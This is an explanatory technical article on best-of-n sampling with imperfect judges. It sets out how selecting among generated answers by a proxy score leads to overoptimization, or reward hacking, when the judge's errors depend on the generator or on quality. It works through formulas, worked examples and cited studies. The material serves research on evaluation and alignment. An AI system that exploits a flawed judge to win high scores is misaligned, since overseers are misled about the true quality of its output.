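# Why Best-of-n Sampling Suffers More When the Judge's Errors Depend on the Generator

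## What are best-of-n sampling, proxy error and an error that depends on the generator?

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. The user gives the model one prompt, collects n answers, has a judge score each one, and keeps the answer with the highest score. The model that writes the answers is called the generator. The judge may be a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or an ordinary language model instructed to grade. Some papers call this method rejection sampling or reranking. It works because a language model's output is partly random. The same prompt can yield a correct proof on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, so extra attempts improve the result if the judge can tell them apart.

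Real judges make mistakes, and how many they make matters less than which answers they misjudge. If a judge misjudges good and bad answers alike, the highest-scoring answer still tends to be a good one. But if the judge approves of the mistakes the generator tends to make, the highest-scoring answer may be one of those mistakes.

### The procedure and its present uses

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write best-of-n as an algorithm with three steps:

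1. Draw n answers to the prompt from the generator, each independently of the others.
2. Obtain the judge's score for every answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The generator and the judge both stay fixed throughout. The price is n times the generation cost, plus the cost of judging.

Much current work concerns agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. An agent can make n complete attempts at a task and have the judge choose among them, but this requires n copies of the working environment, which a program running on a user's laptop doesn't have. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead had the generator propose several next actions at each turn. A second model compared the proposals and chose one, and only that action ran. Accuracy on long command-line tasks rose by 5–10% with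 four or eight proposals per turn, but barely changed with two. The judges were stronger than the generators. The two judges solved about 88% and 82% of the tasks on their own, compared with about 47% and 73% for the two generators.

The generator and the judge can also be the same model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that having the model make parallel attempts and then check them itself raised its score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language-model judge to select among attempts at robotics and medical tasks as well as coding. Developers also use best-of-n in training. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2 partly on answers selected by best-of-n.

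Choosing from more attempts does not always raise the success rate. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a test of judges on stored agent attempts, a single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time. When GPT-5.2 chose among ten attempts, the success rate was slightly lower. With a better-equipped judge, it kept rising as the number of attempts grew. The comparison covers only 14 tasks, so the small drop could be chance, but the lack of any gain from nine additional attempts is harder to attribute to chance.

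### True value, proxy score and proxy error

Best-of-n compares answers to one prompt at a time, so the quantities that matter belong to a single prompt. For that prompt the generator amounts to a probability distribution over answers. Each answer has a true value V, which is how good it really is by the intended standard: whether the proof is correct, say, or how much the reply would help the person who asked. The judge gives the answer a proxy score U. The proxy error X is the difference between the two, so that

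U = V + X.

This equation holds for any judge, because X is defined as U minus V. The judge overrates an answer with a large positive X. The judge's raw units are arbitrary, but researchers can rescale its scores to match V without changing which answer is chosen, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

X varies over the answers the generator produces, so it depends on both the judge and the generator. If a judge badly misgrades verse but the generator never writes verse, the misgrading doesn't affect X. Huang and colleagues therefore measure a judge's quality by the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over answers drawn from the generator. Their framework also allows the judge to come from the generator itself.

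The central assumption in the simplest models of best-of-n is that X is independent of V, so knowing how good an answer is gives no information about how far the judge has misjudged it. This is a strong condition because it rules out a judge that overrates bad answers more than good ones, or the reverse.

### How strongly best-of-n selects

Suppose the scores of the generator's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected score of the winner is then μ + σm_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The table gives some values of m_n and a second measure of selection.

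| n | m_n | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of draws more than sixtyfold, from 16 to 1,000, does not even double m_n. For large n, the expected maximum grows like √(2 log n), a result from classical extreme-value theory that Afrin and Shihab (2026) restate in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. The approximation improves slowly and is still inaccurate at n = 1,000, where it gives 3.72.

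The last column concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the generator's own distribution. It is the average of log(p/q) over the selected answers, where p is the probability that best-of-n returns an answer and q is the probability that the generator produces that answer in one draw. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

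The formula follows from ranks. Give each answer a rank p between 0 and 1, the share of the generator's answers that score below it. For a single draw, p is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The top rank among n draws lies below p only if all n ranks do, which has probability pⁿ, so its density is npⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(npⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. Since log p averages −1/n there, the result, in natural logarithms, is

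KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This derivation doesn't use true value. A judge whose fixed scores were unrelated to quality would shift the distribution as far as a perfect judge would, so the KL divergence measures the amount of selection rather than its benefit.

Many papers have treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In one of their examples, the generator has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap arises because drawing the same answer again adds no new option. If no answer has probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true KL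 divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.02 when δ is one in a million and n = 100. The formula is therefore usually close for long texts, which rarely recur word for word. Mroueh (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that it is exact when scores vary continuously and no two answers share a score.

### Overoptimization and Goodhart's law

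The winner's expected proxy score never falls as n grows, because adding candidates to a pool cannot lower its maximum, but the winner's true value can fall. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy score keeps rising with more selection while the true value levels off or falls. If the true value rises and then falls, the n at which it peaks is the turnover point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the proxy score and true value change with more selection, using a larger reward model's score as a stand-in for the true value. Frauen (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, treats overoptimization as a practical problem of choosing n, since larger pools can amplify the judge's errors.

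Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways this happens into four categories, two of which can arise from selection alone.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. In a simple model, the measure is U = V + X, where V is the goal and X is normally distributed noise independent of V. An answer with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a positive error, so its value falls short of its score. This happens with any inexact measure, but the effect is fairly benign. Gao and colleagues work out a version in which the true value is also normally distributed, and they find that the expected true value always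 rises with the proxy score, though by less than the score does.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a high score comes from a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The measure may be a simplification that is accurate only in ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give an example in which the judge is a reward model. If longer answers are always better in its training data, the judge learns to reward length. Strong selection then favours answers so long that further length adds nothing, and the true value of the winner can fall.

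The remaining categories are causal Goodhart, in which intervening on the measure breaks its link with the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent with different aims exploits the measure. Best-of-n with a fixed generator only filters answers that already exist, so the regressional and extremal effects are the natural ones to examine.

### Three ways for the error to depend on the generator

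The phrase "the judge's errors are correlated with the generator" can mean at least three things, with different consequences for best-of-n. One invented pool of candidates illustrates all three.

Suppose the prompt is a word problem about travel times, and the generator has produced four answers. A is correct and clear, with a true value of 8. B is correct but skips a step, and is worth 6. C is well written but treats minutes as hours, and is worth 4. D makes the same mistake and is hard to follow, and is worth 2. Perfect selection would return A, and a random pick from the pool would be worth 5 on average. The table also gives each answer's share of the generator's output. These shares total 80%, and the other 20% consists of answers that are not in this pool. In every scenario, the judge's errors average +2 over the pool.

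| Answer | V | Share of output | Prompt offset: X, then U | Frequency-linked error: X, then U | Quality-linked error: X, then U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10% | +2, 10 | +1, 9 | 0, 8 |
| B | 6 | 40% | +2, 8 | +4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| C | 4 | 10% | +2, 6 | +1, 5 | +5, 9 |
| D | 2 | 20% | +2, 4 | +2, 4 | +3, 5 |
| Winner | | | A, worth 8 | B, worth 6 | C, worth 4 |

A prompt offset is an error of the same size on every candidate. For example, the judge may score a whole topic too high, or everything in this generator's house style. Adding 2 to all four scores doesn't change their order, so A still wins. A bonus for the generator's style would seriously bias a comparison between two generators, but it does no harm when all the candidates come from one generator and share its style. In Afrin and Shihab's mathematics, the offset appears in the bound on how far the winner's score overstates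 its quality, but not in the bound on how much worse the winner is than the best candidate.

Prompt-level effects can still mislead anyone who tries to measure a judge. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Over all answers to all prompts the correlation was 0.47, which looks respectable. Within a prompt it was 0.27, and selection by the judge captured only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Most of the variation in both sets of scores, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, lay between prompts, where agreement is of no use for choosing among answers to one prompt. (The answers came from several models and instructions rather than from a single generator, so the 21% need not carry over to ordinary best-of-n.)

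The judge in that study also used only about 20 distinct scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in roughly two thirds of comparisons. Landesberg gives an example with four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge scores all four the same, picking one at random yields about 0.74 on average instead of 0.90, however well the judge separates easy prompts from hard ones.

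A frequency-linked error varies with how often the generator produces an answer. A judge might give extra credit to wording that is familiar to it, and the generator's usual answers would be familiar to a judge that resembles the generator. In the table, the judge adds one point to an answer for every 10% of the generator's output that the answer makes up. B, the most common answer, then overtakes A, and the selected value drops from 8, the result of perfect selection, to 6, which is still better than a blind pick. The correlation between error and value across these four candidates is exactly zero, because the common answers include a fairly good one and a poor one. If the generator's usual answer were wrong, the same kind of error would favour that wrong answer.

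A quality-linked error varies with how good the answer is. It is harmful when worse answers receive more generous errors. A shared error, which is a mistake that the generator makes and the judge fails to recognise, produces this pattern. In the last column, the judge grades A and B accurately but also treats minutes as hours, so it accepts the results of C and D. C now has the highest score but is worth only 4, less than the blind pick's average of 5. The correlation between error and value in the pool is about −0.74. Unlike in the usual picture of extremal Goodhart, this can happen without an extreme score or an enormous pool.

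Errors of the same size do less harm when they are unrelated to quality. If the same four errors, 0, 0, +3 and +5, are assigned to the four answers at random, the winner is worth about 6.8, averaged over all possible assignments with ties split evenly. That is well above the blind pick's 5, though below the 8 of perfect selection. Regressional Goodhart still occurs. The winner's score averages 10.75, against 7 for the whole pool, but only about 1.8 of that 3.75 gain is true value, and the rest is error that happened to favor the winner.

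The simple argument for using a judge whose errors are unrelated to the generator's is that independent errors do less damage to best-of-n selection. Best-of-n returns a single answer, so it doesn't average these errors out, and they inflate the winner's score. But they are as likely to raise the score of a good answer as a bad one, so good answers keep part of their advantage. Shared errors raise the scores of bad answers in particular, and each additional draw is another chance to find a bad answer that the judge scores highly.

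## How much does best-of-n gain when errors are independent of quality, and how much when they are correlated with it?

The gain from best-of-n has an exact formula when the true value V and the proxy error X are jointly normal over the generator's answers to a prompt. Jointly normal means that V, X and every weighted sum of them, including the proxy score U = V + X, are normally distributed. Real scores are only roughly jointly normal, but the case is useful because a single number, the correlation between V and X, captures all the dependence between them.

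### The jointly normal case

Let σ_V and σ_X be the standard deviations of V and X, and let c be their covariance. If c is positive, the judge's errors tend to be more generous on good answers than on bad ones. If c is negative, they tend to be more generous on bad answers. The variance of the proxy score is

σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c.

The winner's score exceeds the generator's average score by m_n · σ_U in expectation, as in the previous section. To turn this into true value, consider all the answers that receive some particular score. When V and U are jointly normal, the average true value of those answers is a straight-line function of the score. The slope of the line is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Since U = V + X, the covariance of V and U is σ_V² + c, so each extra point of score brings (σ_V² + c)/σ_U² extra points of true value on average. Best-of-n uses only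 the scores, so the same line applies to the winner. Multiplying the slope by the winner's lead in score gives

expected gain in true value = m_n · (σ_V² + c)/σ_U.

The formula can be shortened to m_n · ρ · σ_V, where ρ is the correlation between the true value and the proxy score. A perfect judge has ρ = 1 and gains m_n · σ_V, so ρ is the fraction of a perfect judge's gain that the actual judge achieves. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove the result in this form in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. It is a special case of a lemma by David and Galambos, which gives the mean and variance of one normal variable for the item at any given rank on another. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates the lemma for use in a search algorithm.

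The average error does not appear in the formula, so a prompt offset leaves the gain unchanged.

### Why positive correlation helps, and where the gain turns negative

The table gives the gains from 100 draws when σ_V = 1. A perfect judge would gain 2.51.

| σ_X | Correlation of V and X | Score points per point of true value | Standard deviation of remaining error | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true value |
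|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 4.34 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.73 | 4.34 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 4.04 | −0.31 |

The middle columns explain the results. Any error that is jointly normal with V splits into a part proportional to V and a remainder independent of V. The proportional part changes how strongly the score responds to quality. With a correlation of +0.5 and σ_X = 1, an answer that is one point better scores 1.5 points higher on average, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.87. Differences in quality are therefore easier to detect than with an independent error of the same total size, so best-of-n gains more when errors favour good answers than when they are independent of quality.

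Negative correlation has the opposite effect because the judge's errors tend to favor the worse answer. At a correlation of −0.5, the errors offset half of the difference in quality between two answers on average. At −0.9, they offset nine tenths, and the gain from 100 draws falls to 0.56, half the gain with an independent error twice as large.

The gain turns negative when the judge's errors, on average, more than cancel the difference in quality between answers. This happens when σ_V² + c is below zero, or equivalently when the correlation between V and X is below −σ_V/σ_X. A correlation cannot be below −1, so in the jointly normal case best-of-n can do harm only if the errors vary more than the true values. With σ_X = 2, the boundary is at −0.5. At a correlation of −0.6, an answer that is one point better scores 0.2 points lower on average, so selecting the highest score mildly favours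 bad answers. Someone who saw only the scores would not notice, because the winner's proxy score rises by 4.04, more than in the independent case with σ_X = 1.

A more negative correlation means a smaller gain, with one exception. If σ_X is smaller than σ_V, the gain falls only until the correlation reaches −σ_X/σ_V, and then it rises again. With σ_X = 0.5, for example, 100 draws gain 2.24 when the error is independent, 2.17 at a correlation of −0.5, and 2.33 at −0.9. At −1 the error is exactly −V/2 plus a constant, so the judge scores good answers too harshly and bad answers too generously. This compresses the scale but keeps the answers in the right order, so the judge still picks the best one.

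All these figures are averages, and individual winners vary around them. David and Galambos's lemma gives the variance. In the independent case with σ_X = 1, the true value of the winner of 100 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.77 around its mean gain of 1.77, and only about 1% of winners are worse than the generator's average answer. At a correlation of −0.9, about 28% are.

A judge with a lower ρ also needs more draws to reach the same expected quality. Reddy M and Karmakar show that for very large n, a judge with correlation ρ needs about n^(1/ρ²) draws to match a perfect judge with n. For smaller n, this formula overstates the number of draws needed, by a factor of up to 24 when ρ = 0.5 and n is at most 16. The two judges match exactly when ρ times m_n for the imperfect judge's number of draws equals m_n for the perfect judge's. By this condition, a judge with ρ = 0.5 needs about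 31 draws to match a perfect judge with four, while the approximation gives 256.

### The regressional identity and what accuracy predicts

When the error is independent of the true value, c = 0 and the slope becomes σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²). This is the regressional Goodhart identity that Gao and colleagues prove:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

The left side is the average true value of the answers that score u. Selecting on the score raises true value and error in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of the gain in score is a gain in true value, so the independent row of the table has 1.77 points of true value in 3.55 points of score. Gao and colleagues also show that the identity holds approximately when the true value is normal and the error is not normal but stays within narrow bounds.

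Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use the identity to ask what a judge's accuracy reveals about best-of-n. Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs that the judge puts in the right order, and it is the usual way to grade reward models. They compute the relation numerically, but the jointly normal case also has a closed form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

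A judge that orders 60% of pairs correctly achieves 31% of a perfect judge's gain. This share rises to 71% at 75% accuracy and 95% at 90% accuracy. If the normal model were right, a judge's accuracy would be enough to predict its share of the gain.

Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models trained on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the truth and used the other nine as judges. Higher accuracy was associated with better selection, but some pairs of models were far from the predicted relation. Under heavy selection, the true value hardly declined when one reward model was the truth, but when another was, it declined with nearly all the judges, including some about as accurate as those that had caused no decline with the first.

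Reddy M and Karmakar applied the formula to code and found that its predictions could be too high or too low. In a synthetic programming task, a judge whose scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with the truth achieved 0.32 of what a perfect judge did at n = 4,096. Language-model judges grading ordinary coding problems had a correlation of about 0.12, yet achieved 0.74 at n = 32. The prediction errors arise partly because ordinary correlation depends on the spacing of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their order. When they estimated the dependence from ranks instead, the median prediction error for the language-model judges was about 4%, compared with 79 percentage points using ordinary correlation.

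Average gains can still follow the normal pattern closely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, and trained much smaller judges on its preferences. Gains grew roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence from the generator or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the judge's training data, whichever was smaller. This rule explained 97–99% of the variation. The normal formula also predicts growth with the square root of the KL divergence, since m_n grows like √(2 log n) and the KL divergence like log n. It does not include the limit that training data puts on the gain, because it holds ρ fixed however large n becomes.

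### When the true value rises with n

In the jointly normal case, the gain is a fixed number times m_n. Since m_n grows with n, the winner's expected true value either keeps rising, stays flat, or keeps falling as n increases, whatever the correlation. Averaging over many prompts doesn't change this, because a sum of multiples of m_n is another multiple of m_n. A true-value curve that rises and then falls is therefore evidence against joint normality on at least some of the prompts. Gao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for independent noise. Their gold scores rose and then fell, so either the noise was not normally distributed or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

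In general, the winner's expected true value rises with n if E[V | U = u] rises with u over the whole range of scores. Under this condition, answers with higher scores have greater true value on average, and an extra draw changes the winner only when it scores higher than the current best. The jointly normal case meets the condition whenever σ_V² + c is positive, because E[V | U = u] then increases linearly with u.

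Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact version in terms of ranks. Let Q(p) be the average true value of the generator's answers at rank p, with ranks defined as in the KL calculation. Since the winner's rank has density npⁿ⁻¹,

expected true value of the winner = ∫ Q(p) · npⁿ⁻¹ dp,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Moving from n to n + 1 draws changes this by

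∫ pⁿ(1 − p) dQ(p).

The weight pⁿ(1 − p) is the probability that the first n answers all rank below p and the new one ranks above it. It peaks at p = n/(n + 1), so whether a hundredth draw helps depends mainly on how true value changes with score around the 99th percentile. A judge can therefore be accurate on nearly all of the generator's answers and still make the hundredth draw harmful.

The word problem from the previous section shows how this happens. When the judge shared the generator's mistake of treating minutes as hours, answers D, B, A and C scored 5, 6, 8 and 9. Their true values, in the same order, were 2, 6, 8 and 4, so E[V | U = u] rises and then falls at the top. Now suppose a generator produces just these four answers, equally often. The expected true value of the winner is

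- 5 for one draw,
- 5.5 for two,
- 5.375 for three,
- 5.125 for four,
- 4.88 for five.

It approaches 4 as n grows. This judge orders four of the six pairs correctly, and its scores correlate with true value at 0.42. A normal model with that correlation would predict a gain at every n.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes for the true-value curve: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. When the variables are jointly normal, the curve can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve can turn at most once, which is true when E[V | U = u] turns at most once, but a more irregular judge could produce more turns. Gui and colleagues prove the general rule that the true-value curve never has more turns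 than E[V | U = u].

They also show that the true value need not be normal for selection to keep helping. If the error is normal and independent of V, the slope of E[V | U = u] at any score is

Var(V | U = u)/σ_X²,

where Var(V | U = u) is the variance of true value among answers with that score. A variance is never negative, so the curve never falls. This covers the common case in which an answer is simply right or wrong. Independence alone does not guarantee a rising curve, because independent errors with heavy tails can make E[V | U = u] fall at high scores.

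### Independent errors never make best-of-n worse than one draw

A weaker guarantee holds for every error distribution. If V has a finite average, X is independent of V over the generator's answers to a prompt, and no two answers have the same score, then the winner's expected true value is at least that of a single draw, for every n.

When the judge's errors are independent of quality, best-of-two picks the better answer at least half the time. Both errors come from the same distribution, so their difference is equally likely to favour either answer, and the better answer's higher true value can only raise its chance of winning.

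The proof for any n starts from the probability of winning. Let F(u) be the share of the generator's answers that score below u. An answer with score u beats the other n − 1 draws with probability F(u)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws can be the winner, so

expected true value of the winner = E[V · nF(U)ⁿ⁻¹].

The selection weight, nF(U)ⁿ⁻¹, averages 1 because F(U) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gain over a single draw is therefore the covariance between V and the selection weight.

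Now take answers with a particular true value v and average their selection weight over the error:

w(v) = E[nF(v + X)ⁿ⁻¹].

Because X is independent of V, this average uses the same distribution of errors for every v. Raising v raises v + X for every possible error, and F never decreases, so w(v) never decreases either. The gain is the covariance of V and w(V). If V′ is a second, independent draw of the true value, that covariance equals

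½ · E[(V − V′)(w(V) − w(V′))].

The two factors in the product never have opposite signs, so the gain cannot be negative. This step is Chebyshev's association inequality, which Gui and colleagues also use in their proofs, along with the same formula for the winner's value.

The result holds without the condition about ties if the judge breaks them at random, which is equivalent to adding a tiny independent error to each score. The proof also works without full independence, as long as better answers are at least as likely as worse ones to score above any given level. Many judges with dependent errors satisfy this, including every jointly normal judge in the table with a positive gain.

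Independent errors, however large, cannot make the winner worse on average than a single draw. So if the winner's average true value falls below that of a single draw by more than chance would explain, the judge's errors depend on quality for at least some prompts. No rescaling of the judge's scores could make the errors independent, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. In a public set of answers to Python programming problems, Gui and colleagues found that selection by three reward models lowered the share of correct programs from the second draw onward. By 32 draws, the share had fallen by 16.5 percentage points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B.

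Average quality staying above its starting value is much weaker evidence, since it doesn't show that errors are independent. In another test by Reddy M and Karmakar, a simple learned judge chose among short programs, and true quality was the share of test cases a program passed. Average quality was 0.079 for a single draw, peaked near n = 512, and fell to 0.104 at n = 2,048, still above the start. The fall after the peak rules out joint normality, but the fact that quality stayed above its starting value doesn't show whether the errors were dependent or merely heavy-tailed.

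It is also not enough for the errors to be uncorrelated with quality, because zero correlation does not guarantee independence unless the two are jointly normal or meet some other special condition. A judge's average error can be the same for good and bad answers while its errors vary more on the bad ones, and then the highest scores may go mostly to bad answers.

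## When does dependence make drawing more samples harmful?

Errors that average zero at every quality level can still ruin selection if they vary more on worse answers. Suppose the judge scores good answers exactly but makes random errors on poor ones. In a large pool, some poor answer will have a positive error large enough to put its score above that of every good answer. This can happen even if the errors are normally distributed rather than heavy-tailed.

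### Errors that vary more on some answers than on others

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when optimizing a flawed score still raises the true value. In one theorem, they prove that the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. The theorem assumes that the true value has no upper bound, and that the error is independent of the true value and has a tail that falls off fast enough. A footnote gives an example showing that the result can fail without independence, even if the error averages zero at every true value.

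In the example, V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero otherwise. The judge is therefore noisy on the middle 68% of answers and accurate on the best 16% and the worst 16%. According to the footnote, the average true value approaches 0 as the threshold rises.

The limit is actually 1. Consider answers with a very high score t. Among the noisy answers, the density of those with true value v is proportional to

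e^(−v²/2) · e^(−(t − v)²/8) = e^(−t²/8) · e^(−5v²/8) · e^(tv/4).

The first factor on the right is the same for every v, and the second does not change with t. The third grows faster with t when v is larger, so as t rises, the noisy answers with score t increasingly have v close to 1, the top of the interval. An accurately scored answer has score t only if its true value is t, and the density of such answers is proportional to e^(−t²/2). As t grows, this becomes negligible next to e^(−t²/8), so the share of excellent answers among the top scores shrinks toward zero.

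The footnote's point still holds after the correction, because the gain is still bounded. With independent errors of the same size, it would grow without limit. The table gives the expected true value of the winner, calculated numerically, for these two cases and for a variant in which only poor answers are noisy. In every case, a single draw has an average true value of 0.

| Draws | Noise on every answer | Noise only for V in [−1, 1] | Noise only for V in [−3, −1] |
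|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Limit | none | 1 | −1 |

The judge in the footnote makes no errors on nearly a third of answers, yet it selects worse answers than a judge that is equally noisy on all of them. When every score is noisy, errors can also lift excellent answers to the top score. The footnote's judge scores the best answers without noise, so they lose this chance. With this judge, the average value of the selected answer peaks at about 0.6 with seven draws, falls to about 0.3 near 100, and then climbs very slowly. Even answers that score 20 are worth only 0.77 on average, and it would take roughly 10²² draws for the winner to score that high.

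In the last column, the noisy interval is [−3, −1], so the judge is accurate on 84% of answers and noisy only on poor ones. By the same calculation, the weight e^(tv/4) is now largest at the top of the new interval, v = −1, so the limit is −1, which is below the generator's average of 0. Independent errors could never push the limit below that average, because they leave the winner at least as good on average as a single draw. The danger is easy to miss because, with up to 100 draws, this judge beats the one that is noisy on every answer. Its winner becomes worse than a random pick only somewhere between 100 and 1,000 draws.

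Gui and colleagues prove a general rule of this kind, which they call "scale beats shift". Suppose true values lie in a bounded range and the errors are normal with mean zero, but their standard deviation σ(v) changes continuously with the true value and is largest at a single value v*. Then the winner's expected true value tends to v* as n grows. If v* is below the generator's average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. The reason lies in the logarithm of the density of a score s at true value v, which contains the terms

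−s²/(2σ(v)²) + sv/σ(v)².

At extreme scores the s² term dominates, and it depends on the true value only through the size of the errors. The true value enters directly only in the smaller term, which determines the outcome when several quality levels are equally noisy. This is why the limit in the footnote's example is the top of the noisy interval.

Gui and colleagues also simulated the rule. They spread true values evenly between about −1.73 and 1.73 and made the errors about seven times as variable on the worst answers as on the best. They adjusted the overall noise to give six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95. At correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the winner's true value peaked at 4, 6, 12 and 32 draws respectively and was clearly lower at 512. At 0.5 it fell by 1.94, which must have left the winner below the average of 0, since no answer is worth more than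 1.73. Even the judge with a correlation of 0.8, which ordered 83% of pairs correctly, picked a winner whose true value fell by 0.6 after the peak. At 0.9 and 0.95 no fall appeared within 512 draws, although the theory predicts one eventually. When the errors were larger on better answers instead, the winner's true value was highest at 512 draws at all six correlations.

Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true value is the most likely explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, but they did not test this. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed scores, and light-tailed errors that were independent of true value should not have caused it to decline.

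### The race between right and wrong answers

Many tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-n on such tasks as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Best-of-n succeeds when the right answer scores higher. If the generator is right with probability p on each draw, a pool of n answers contains about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones.

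The start and the end of this race depend on different properties of the judge. With two draws, the probability of success is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q,

where q is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. This is greater than p exactly when q is above one half, so a second draw helps whenever the judge orders right and wrong answers better than a coin flip would. With very many draws, only the upper tails of the two groups' scores matter.

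Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The means determine whether accuracy rises or falls at first as more samples are drawn, and the standard deviations determine whether it rises or falls in the end. This gives four phases. The last column shows the share of problems in each phase in Yano and colleagues' data, classified by the means and variances of the scores.

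| Mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers higher | Right answers | Rises towards 100% | 18% |
| Right answers higher | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 | 71% |
| Wrong answers higher | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% | 1% |
| Wrong answers higher | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0 | 10% |

If the scores of right and wrong answers have equal spreads, the group with the higher mean eventually supplies the top-scoring answer as more samples are drawn. When right answers have the higher mean, this is equivalent to the judge's error being independent of correctness. In this model, accuracy can therefore rise and then fall only if the error depends on correctness.

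Yano and colleagues estimate when the fall begins by comparing the two groups' top scores. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this expression equal for right and wrong answers gives the turnover scale

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.5, the estimate is about 7. With a spread gap of 0.3, it is about 260. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to small differences in spread, which are hard to measure from a modest number of answers.

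Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the top wrong score catches up with the top right score, rather than the n that gives the highest accuracy. The two agreed well in their simulations, but they can be far apart. Suppose half of the generator's answers are right, and right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at 65% with five draws, close to the estimated n* of 7, then falls to 45% at 100 draws and 21% at 1,000. If the standard deviation is 1.3 instead, accuracy peaks at 71% with about 15 draws, far below the estimated n* of 260, where accuracy is 64%.

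The best n depends on the score at which an answer is most likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are the generator's overall odds multiplied by the ratio of the two score densities at s. When wrong answers have the larger spread, this ratio peaks at

s* = (μ_cσ_w² − μ_wσ_c²) / (σ_w² − σ_c²).

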